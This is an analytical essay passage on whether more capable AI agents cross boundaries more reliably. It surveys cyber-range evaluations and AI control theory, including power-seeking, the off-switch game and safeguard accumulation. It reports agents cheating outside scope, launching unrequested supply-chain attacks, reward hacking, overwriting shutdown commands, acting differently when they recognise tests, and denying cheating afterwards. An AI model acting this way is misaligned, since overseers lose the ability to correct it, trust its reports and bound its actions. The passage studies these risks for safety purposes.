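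## Whether more capable AI agents cross boundaries more reliably

Tests of AI agents provide some evidence on the counter-claim that stronger optimizers make exploits dependable. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. During 2026, these agents became much better at breaking into computer systems when told to. Whether they also became more likely to break in unasked depends on the model and the test. There is hardly any data on how often their unrequested attempts succeed.

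These are separate quantities. Suppose an agent attempts something outside its task in a fraction $p$ of runs, and a fraction $s$ of those attempts work. The agent then crosses the boundary successfully in a fraction

$$p \times s$$

of all runs. When researchers tell an agent to attack, they measure its ability and learn nothing about $p$. An agent could be very able and never try, or try constantly and fail.

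The agents in these tests exploited software flaws and misplaced trust rather than weak physical couplings. Like the bribe to the chess referee, these are strong influences that the rules forbid. The tests are therefore mainly relevant to the third claim of the brittleness reply, that an optimizer scored on robust outcomes will settle on in-domain solutions.

### Break-ins that the testers asked for

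The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for agents to attack. Attacking one of them requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model, made by Anthropic, became the first to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The later version also completed the attack on a second network, which the earlier version had failed to do, in 3 of 10 runs.

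The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If both versions were equally likely to succeed and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, the later version would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. These networks also had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

In December 2026, AISI reported results on a harder network called Zero Energy, which had modern protections and no deliberately planted route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agents received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not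 cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15 hours and \$168 per success, compared with 43 hours and \$429.

The counter-claim predicts this pattern. But twelve successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence, and all twelve took place on one network. Thompson's tone discriminator would also have passed any number of tests on its own chip at its usual temperature.

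A configuration error also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems from the start, without first taking over the machines on the outside. Part of their route was therefore a neglected coupling that a corrected network would not have. AISI plans to fix the error in the next version and to test agents from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much of the perfect record depended on the error.

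Zero Energy had automated protection but no people watching and responding, so it hardly tests robustness to human interference. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Tests on several different targets are better evidence that the ability transfers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long scenarios, a result that matters more than the average if an attacker can try repeatedly rather than only once.

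### Attempts that nobody requested

AISI also looked for attempts to leave the intended domain during its cyber tests, which allow hacking only within a stated scope. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside that scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but they all did in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

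AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of its training have a large effect. The rates are lower bounds, because the AI model that did the monitoring may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards would not have helped much, since they often didn't admit to cheating, or described it as allowed.

If success means going undetected, none of these attempts succeeded. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated without being caught in any result they have published. But they would not know about a cheat they had missed, so this is better evidence about the attempts they found than about how often attempts succeed.

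In a second AISI test, in September 2026, newer models did cross boundaries far more often than older ones. The test covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. AISI ran the whole test in simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

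These percentages are values of $p \times s$, so GPT-6 Astra may have tried in about 30% of runs and nearly always succeeded, or tried in every run and succeeded less than a third of the time. Its rate was 4.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If its attempts were 2.2 times as likely to work, as in Irregular's scenarios, it must also have made about twice as many. This estimate is rough because the tasks were different, but it shows how greater ability can raise the number of successful boundary crossings even if the tendency to try stays the same.

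GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% partly reflects how AISI set up the test.

Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete half the time, where the length is how long the task takes human experts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different answers depending on how it counted runs in which the model had exploited a bug or used a forbidden strategy:

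| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, but in AISI's tests the model's rate was unremarkable. How often a model cheats therefore depends on the tasks, and METR says the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate.

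When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, because the model had apparently cheated in every run. This suggests that the model cheats more when an honest solution is hard to find. Engineers on the K2 and Hiten missions similarly turned to a weak effect when the ordinary method was unavailable.

### A habit instead of an exploit

An exploit that works on one system in twenty is brittle. But suppose there are twenty such exploits, each working on an independent 5% of systems. An agent that knows one of them succeeds on 5% of systems. An agent that tries all twenty on each system succeeds on

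$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of them. No single exploit has become more robust. What transfers is the procedure for finding one that works, just as a calibration procedure can work on many chips although each chip needs different settings. Like calibration, it requires access to the system and room for failed attempts. Up to nineteen exploits may fail before one works, and any failure could alert somebody.

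Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's conditions during training, stops a robot controller from relying on any one quirk of the simulator. Similarly, if an AI agent trains on thousands of tasks with different flaws, memorizing one flaw is useless. But if many of the tasks have some flaw, looking for flaws works across them, so the variation may reward that habit.

Suppose a fraction $e$ of the training tasks have a flaw that the agent can find and use to get full marks. The agent solves a task honestly with probability $h$, and looking for a flaw first costs it $c$ in score. If it finds none, it attempts the honest solution. The habit then raises the average score when

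$$e\,(1 - h) > c$$

If 10% of tasks have flaws and the habit has a cost of 0.02, it is worthwhile for an agent that can solve 20% of tasks honestly, but not for one that can solve 90%. A designer can discourage the habit by removing flaws, punishing their use, or training the agent on tasks it can solve. A more capable agent may solve more tasks honestly, which makes the habit less useful, but it may also find more flaws, and find them more easily. Capability alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

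An experiment at Anthropic shows that training an agent on exploitable tasks can change its behavior well beyond those tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to earn high scores without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt to sabotage research code, although the training had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

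MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model safety training on ordinary chat conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in similar conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

The researchers also found ways to prevent cheating from spreading to other misconduct. More varied safety training helped, as did stopping the model from cheating in the first place. They also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat on the tasks, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. Learning an exploit therefore does not automatically produce a general tendency to misbehave, and much depends on how training presents the exploit. Because the researchers chose exploitable tasks and supplied the ideas for cheating, the experiment shows that misconduct can spread this way but not how often it does in normal training.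 They also did not set out to measure whether the model's exploits were more likely to succeed in new settings.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how often AI models cheat on programming tasks with no honest solution. They changed the tests for these tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by tampering with the tests. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, passed 76% of one set of these tasks, and stronger models generally passed more often than weaker ones.

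AISI's finding that cheating attempts did not increase with capability is compatible with this. *ImpossibleBench* counts only cheating that works ($p \times s$), whereas AISI counts attempts ($p$). If models of every strength tried to cheat equally often, the stronger ones would still pass more of the impossible tasks.

### Instructions and training that reduced the behavior

Clear instructions can greatly reduce how often agents cross boundaries. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and report a flawed test instead of working around it, its rate of successful cheating on one set of tasks fell from about 90% to about 1%. After AISI changed the instructions in its supply-chain test to explicitly restrict the agent to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra only occasionally succeeded in attacking simulated internet targets. But for agents whose behavior shifts over time, *Frontier AI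 Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) finds that safety reminders and restrictions in the prompt give "only superficial protection".

Differences in training may explain why some capable models cheat much less than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the startup Gray Swan, which tested models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra had also succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so a model that is very good at breaking into systems can evidently still have a low measured tendency to exploit a test.

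OpenAI's tests also found that its newer model crossed boundaries less often. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the newer model as less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found the opposite for supply-chain attacks. Both results could be correct, because training may teach a model to respect one kind of boundary but not another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

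The results for four OpenAI models, listed from oldest to newest, show how little the tests overlap. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned attack on Zero Energy, success in completed runs | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Detected cheating attempts (AISI) | 11.4% | 12.6% | – | – |
| Completed out-of-scope supply-chain attacks (AISI) | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% | – |
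| Went beyond the authorized target (OpenAI) | – | 48% | 0% | – |
| Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | – | – | – | 0.8% |

The newer models do clearly better only on attacks they were assigned. Of the three tests of unrequested behavior that cover more than one model, one shows little change, one a steep rise and one a steep fall. Each test compares two or three models that differ in training as well as capability, so none shows the effect of capability alone. Safeguards also differ, since AISI disabled them for the Zero Energy and supply-chain tests, while the standard safeguards on the public version of GPT-6 Astra are meant to block such attacks.

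Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its supply-chain result. A model that recognizes a simulation might behave better to make a good impression, or worse because no real system can be harmed, so the direction of the error is unclear. However, AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organizations during another test, so the behavior also occurs outside simulations.

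The problem also affects the encouraging results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of reward hacking could therefore mean that it is less inclined to cheat, or that it is better at noticing when somebody is checking. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for developers to see, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide its faults.

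## Whether demanding robust outcomes leads to control of the surroundings

A museum can keep the air around a painting at 50% humidity in three ways. It can seal the painting in a glass case, so that changes in the room hardly reach it. It can run machines that add or remove moisture. Or it can remove whatever makes the humidity change, which may mean keeping visitors out if the gallery is crowded.

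The glass case is an example of tolerance, which means choosing a design that disturbances do not affect. The machines are an example of regulation, which means keeping an outcome steady by acting against disturbances. Closing the gallery to the public removes the source of the disturbance, as builders of quantum computers try to do when they isolate qubits. All three can produce the same reading on a humidity meter, so scoring an optimizer only on that reading does not favor the glass case over the locked door.

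An optimizer scored on robust outcomes might take control of more of its surroundings, since that would leave fewer things to go wrong. This possibility is a problem for the claim that it will settle on in-domain solutions.

### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer in the study of control systems, worked out how much a regulator must be able to do. Suppose the gallery has four kinds of day and the museum's machines have four settings. The table shows the humidity for each combination.

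| Kind of day | Add 10 points | Do nothing | Remove 10 points | Remove 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Normal | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Damp | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Wet | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

With all four settings, the staff can keep the humidity at 50% every day. If the machines can only do nothing or remove 10 points, the staff can at best alternate between two levels, such as 40% and 60%. No other pair of settings would do better, because each setting produces a different humidity on each kind of day.

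*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, gives the general rule as

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where $V(D)$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V(R)$ the variety of the regulator's responses, $V(E)$ the variety that remains in the outcome, and $K$ the reduction due to passive buffering. If variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, four kinds of day have a variety of 2 and two settings a variety of 1, which leaves 1, or two humidity levels. A glass case that made dry days indistinguishable from normal ones, and damp days from wet ones, would supply a $K$ of 1. Two suitable settings would then be enough for a steady humidity.

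The museum's three options correspond to the three terms on the right. Tolerance increases $K$, regulation increases $V(R)$, and removing a source reduces $V(D)$. The law sets a minimum for their combined effect, regardless of how much each contributes. An optimizer that must handle more kinds of disturbance may need more responses, but a machine with twenty settings instead of four still controls only the humidity in one room.

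### What a dependable controller has to know

A regulator also needs some information about what it is regulating against. Suppose a damp wall adds $d$ points of humidity an hour, and a dehumidifier removes $k$ points an hour for every point by which the humidity exceeds its target. The excess $x$ then follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = d - kx$$

and settles at $d/k$. With $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, the room stays 2 points too humid. A machine four times as strong reduces the excess to half a point, but no finite strength removes it completely.

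The usual remedy is to add a memory $m$, which accumulates the past error at some rate $c$ and adds to the machine's output:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = d - kx - m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = cx$$

The memory stops changing only when $x$ is zero, and by then $m$ equals $d$. If the wall becomes damper, $m$ rises to the new value and the excess disappears again. The memory is a very small model of the outside world that represents the disturbance as a constant. For a disturbance that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a part that oscillates with the same period.

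The staff could also set a machine to remove exactly 2 points an hour, with no sensor or memory, but this would fail as soon as the wall or the machine changed slightly. For linear systems, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that a controller can keep working after small changes of specified kinds in the system only if it has feedback from the quantity it regulates and an internal model of the signals it has to track or reject. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, develops a more elementary version using only sets and functions.

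A controller can satisfy this principle with almost no information. The dehumidifier's model is a single number that doesn't describe walls or rain.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that have to cope with a wide range of changes. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. The environment can be changed, for instance by fixing one variable or adding noise to another. If the agent decides optimally under every such change and every random mixture of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of everything that affects its score, along with their probabilities. Exceptions occur only in environments with very finely tuned parameters.

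A simple case shows how decisions can reveal hidden probabilities. A doctor decides whether to refer patients to a hospital, and gains a point for referring a sick patient but loses one for referring a healthy patient. A fraction $\theta$ of patients are sick. Now suppose that a treatment cures a random fraction $q$ of all patients before they see the doctor. The doctor should refer patients only if more than half of them are still sick, or

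$$(1-q)\,\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An observer who sees the doctor stop referring patients when $q$ passes 0.375 can calculate that $\theta$ is 0.8, even if nobody wrote that number down.

If the doctor's score may fall up to 0.1 short of the best possible, the same observation shows only that $\theta$ lies between 0.72 and 0.88. Richens and Everitt prove that in general an agent's causal model becomes less exact as the allowed shortfall grows, and that it may omit weak causal links. An agent can therefore perform well without learning about many weak couplings, but to get near-perfect results under all changes it must learn about those that affect the score.

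The proof applies only if the agent knows what has changed, its best decision depends on the environment, and it has to do well under changes to every relevant variable. The agent's decision also can't affect the environment that determines its score, as when a doctor diagnoses patients without treating them. This last condition excludes most robots and planning agents, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

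None of these results shows that an agent will try to take control. They concern the responses and knowledge that good performance requires, and a weather forecaster can understand storms without any wish or ability to stop one. But Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with a causal model can work out good decisions for any other objective that depends on the same variables. An agent that learned about its surroundings to become dependable would therefore know more about how to act on them, if it had a reason to.

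### A reason to keep adding safeguards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a reason in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. Although the goal is finite, the AI can never be completely certain that it has finished, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. Because it has no other goal, it will keep checking, or make more paperclips in case some are defective, to gain even a tiny increase in the probability of success.

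How long this continues depends on what the extra precautions cost. Suppose a plan fails with a probability of 5%, and each safeguard halves that probability at a cost of 0.001. If success is worth $V$, the expected value with $n$ safeguards is

$$V\left(1 - \frac{0.05}{2^n}\right) - 0.001\,n$$

If success is worth $V$, the $n$th safeguard adds $0.05V/2^n$ in expected value and is worthwhile as long as this exceeds 0.001. When $V$ is 1, the agent adds five safeguards, leaving a failure rate of about one in 640. When $V$ is 100, it adds twelve, leaving a failure rate of about one in 82,000. If safeguards had no downside, the agent would keep adding them indefinitely.

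The number of safeguards grows slowly as the stakes rise. Even if success is worth a million, the agent stops at 25 safeguards. The kind of safeguard matters more than the number. Twenty-five extra copies of a file would hardly bother anybody, but a safeguard could be a second power supply that somebody else needs, or a lock that keeps people away from the machine.

The agent also chooses safeguards by their effect on its own score, which may leave out harm to others. Suppose each safeguard in the example also does 0.1 worth of harm to bystanders. When success is worth 1, the first safeguard adds only 0.025, so the agent should add none if everyone's interests count. If its score leaves out the bystanders, it still adds five. This requires no desire for power, and the same thing happens when a factory does not pay for its pollution.

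The example also assumes that every new safeguard halves the remaining risk, which stops being true once the safeguards share a cause of failure. An agent that still wanted more reliability would need a different kind of safeguard, or might find it easier to remove the shared cause.

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made a broader argument about motives in 2008. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes Omohundro and Bostrom's proposal that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent can't finish a task if it no longer exists or if somebody has changed its goal, and it can do most tasks better with more resources and information. Instrumental convergence would mean that designers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a harmless task.

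### Counting the goals that favor power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in a shutdown state or in any one of three other states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for much larger environments, in which an option is optimal for most assignments of rewards if it leads to more states than the alternatives.

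They define the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to earn from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $V^*_R$ is the total value an optimal agent can obtain starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two random rewards.

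This definition averages over possible goals, while robustness concerns one goal under many conditions. The two are related because an agent with several routes open can switch when one fails. But an agent with a known goal and a dependable route to it may gain nothing from the other options.

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* also establish less about human beings than the title might suggest. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking agents disempower others. They point out that superhuman AI systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers do not pick reward functions at random. They add in a footnote that a reward function does not always describe a trained agent's goals.

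Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that how an agent would act under most rearrangements of its rewards tells us little about what it will do, since it acts on the rewards it has. He also shows that the results depend on how one counts states. In his example, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the four-state case, nine such states would put the highest reward in Dreamland for three quarters of all reward assignments. Most agents would then choose something very like shutdown, according to the same reasoning that predicted they would avoid it.

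A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad argues that the number of states, which the original argument relied on, would then no longer predict behavior well. This seems right, and it weakens the theorems as predictions about any particular AI system.

Tarsney nevertheless finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He models agents that choose between branching paths, and concludes that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without knowledge of the agent's goals. For example, a laboratory and a law firm are useful for different things. The idea is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

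The safeguards example concerns what would make success at one particular goal more certain, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. It is more vulnerable to another of Thorstad's objections. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with similar concerns would count a safeguard's harm to people as a loss far greater than the 0.001 in the example.

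Thorstad thinks language models may already have some concern of this kind. He told one to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up research. But a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of how a model acts when carrying out a task. The model that Anthropic's researchers trained on exploitable tasks also behaved well in conversations but misbehaved as an agent.

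### Bounded tasks and ordinary engineering

Designers can also give an agent a task that does not reward endless precautions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. For example, a translation service's task ends when it delivers the translation, so it would gain nothing from further precautions.

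In the safeguards example, suppose the designer asks only for a 99% chance of success and gives no credit for more. The agent then needs three safeguards however valuable the outcome is, because three reduce the failure rate to about 0.6%. A spending limit of 0.003 has the same effect. A fixed operating range also helps, because an agent designing a circuit for −20 to 60 °C earns no credit for making it work at 80 °C.

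Time limits can reduce what an agent has to know as well as what it has to do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the theorem about causal models to agents that pursue varied goals over many steps. But it also proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how its actions change its environment. Such an agent has little use for a plan to secure its surroundings later.

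These limits have two weaknesses. A threshold removes the reason to go further, but it doesn't rule out an extravagant plan that also meets it, so the designer has to limit resources too. The limits also reduce expected value. When success is worth 100, stopping at three safeguards gives up about 0.6 in expected value to save 0.009 on safeguards. People who badly need a dependable result will therefore be tempted to relax the limits, and are likely to do so when the stakes are highest.

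Most ordinary engineering gets its robustness from tolerance. Engineers build bridges to carry more than the expected load, and they usually design for wind instead of trying to block it. The photonic chips designed with a model of manufacturing errors and the neural networks retrained for imprecise hardware were also tolerant designs. Tolerance is often the cheapest option because designers build it in once and it needs no sensors or constant effort. Removing a disturbance may require authority over something that belongs to somebody else. Engineers do remove disturbances when they have that authority, as when an airport drives birds away from its runways.

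But the circuits and simulated robots in the earlier experiments could not remove the disturbances, so they are poor evidence about what an optimizer would choose if it could also control the thermostat. Similarly, the evolved circuit that used an outside clock depended on its surroundings without controlling them. An agent that depended on such a clock and could protect it would have a reason to do so.

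### When people count as disturbances

Whether demanding robust outcomes sets an agent against people depends partly on what counts as a disturbance. Suppose a company trains an agent under varied conditions and scores a trial as a failure whenever a person stops the agent partway through. Being stopped by a person then affects the score in the same way as a power cut. The agent could tolerate being stopped by keeping a copy of itself running elsewhere, counteract it by restarting, or remove its source by disabling the off switch.

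*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this choice with a simple model. A robot has a plan whose value to a human, $U$, may be negative. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Waiting has no advantage if the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning that might strike. Suppose the human allows the plan with probability $p$, regardless of the plan's value $U$. Waiting is then worth $pU$, which is never better than carrying out a good plan or dropping a bad one.

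The result changes if the robot's goal is to benefit the human, it is unsure what the human wants, and the human's decision reflects the plan's real value. Suppose the robot believes the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting without asking is worth 0.4 on average. A rational human would block the plan only in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.8 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because it can learn from the human's decision whether the plan is good.

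Human mistakes reduce this advantage. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $0.8 - 1.2e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure its plan is good, it should defer only to a human who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. An overconfident robot may therefore bypass people whose judgement is better than its own.

For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait as

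$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the plan as its value rises, and $P(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if its best guess were overruled at random. It waits when the information in the human's decision is worth more than this loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions are often unrealistic.

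The model doesn't show that designers can build such a robot. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, and the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

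Another approach is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning methods can find the same best behavior as they would without interruptions, if the interruptions are not too frequent. Such an agent would still have to cope with heat and noise, but training would not reward it for working around its operators' interruptions.

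### What experiments with AI agents have found

Recent experiments provide some evidence that AI agents take control of what they need to achieve a result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which agents played chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program. Some occasionally altered the board in their favor, especially when the researchers had told them that they could not win by normal play. In another test, researchers gave models maths problems and told them partway through that they would be shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to.

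The shutdown test resembles the safeguards argument, since a model that stops cannot finish the problems. But the behavior alone doesn't show whether the model acted to protect the result or had learned to remove any obstacle in a program without considering who put it there. Either tendency would be a problem, but only the tendency to protect the result would be expected to grow stronger as success became more valuable.

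Agents on real computer systems often already have more access than they need. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) explains that companies grant permissions by role, and roles change slowly, but they assign tasks hour by hour. Several agents may therefore be able to alter one another's work, although each is responsible only for its own part. The study examines whether agents that compete for shared resources respect those assignments when no technical control forces them to.

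Narrower permissions would limit what an agent can do, but they can also interfere with its work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs only read access to summarize reported problems in a software project, but needs permission to change the code for its next task, repairing the software. A user who wants both tasks to succeed without interruptions has a reason to grant the wider access from the start. A demand for dependable results can therefore lead users to expand an agent's reach, even if the agent never asks for more.

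A score based on completed tasks would not show whether the agent had misused this access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that different ways of reaching the same goal can require different resources, and that success does not show that an agent stayed within its authority.

These experiments leave open whether requiring greater reliability makes agents take more control of their surroundings. To test this, researchers could give agents the same task with different required success rates, and count the extra permissions they obtain and the backup copies and barriers they create. They could then penalize the agent for each safeguard. If the safeguards example describes these agents well, the count should rise with the required success rate and fall with the size of the penalty.

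## Harm from attempts that fail or half succeed

An exploit attempt can do damage even when it fails. A Rowhammer attack that misses its target may corrupt somebody else's data, and a thief who can't open a safe may ruin the lock. So even if the brittleness reply were right that exploits rarely work, we couldn't tell from that alone how much harm they do.

Suppose an optimizer makes $N$ attempts, and each succeeds with probability $p$. A success does harm $H$ and a failure does harm $h$. The expected harm is

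$$N\,[\,pH + (1-p)\,h\,]$$

Suppose a successful attempt does $H = 50$ units of harm and a failed one does $h = 1$. An exploit that works 1% of the time then does 1.49 units of harm per attempt on average, two thirds of it from failures. An exploit that works 30% of the time does 15.7 units per attempt, less than 5% of it from failures. The brittle exploit therefore does more harm in total only if the optimizer tries it more than about 10.5 times as often.

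Sometimes $h$ is zero. Thompson's evolved circuits harmed nobody when they made errors on a laboratory bench, and for exploits like that, harm does fall in proportion to the success rate. But whether failures are harmless depends on where the attempts take place and what they affect, which the success rate doesn't measure.

### Half successes

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The connected networks had over 60,000 computers (Spafford 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). Morris had not meant the program to interfere with their normal use. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and usually moved on if the computer reported one. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which cites court documents, Morris worried that administrators would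 make their computers report a copy falsely, so he had the program copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

The worm added copies of itself to already infected computers far too often. Suppose nearly every vulnerable computer already has a copy, and each copy contacts ten computers an hour. One contact in seven adds another copy, so the number of copies doubles about every half hour. At one in 7,000, doubling would have taken about 20 days. The copies piled up and overloaded the machines. The worm reached thousands of computers and disrupted internet connections for many days, according to Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

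The worm spread as Morris intended, but it did not stay harmless. He had added the one-in-seven rule to keep people from interfering with the worm. Without that rule, it would have been easier to block and would have done less damage.

An ecological project on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, half succeeded in a different way. Sailors had brought cats to the island, and the cats were killing seabirds, so rangers removed them, finishing by 2000. But the cats had also been eating rabbits. Within a few years rabbit numbers rose above 100,000, and the rabbits stripped much of the island's vegetation. Ecologists disagree about how much of this to blame on the loss of the cats, because a virus that had limited rabbit numbers was losing its effect at about the same time. Australia then spent roughly 25 million Australian dollars on removing the island's rabbits, rats and mice,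 and declared success in 2014.

This project was authorized, so it was not an exploit, but it shows that the formula can need more than two outcomes. An intervention that works on one part of a system and disturbs another can do more harm than either total failure or total success. If the cats' disappearance caused even part of the rabbit boom, the vegetation would have done better if the hunters had failed completely or removed both animals at once.

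### Break-ins during tests
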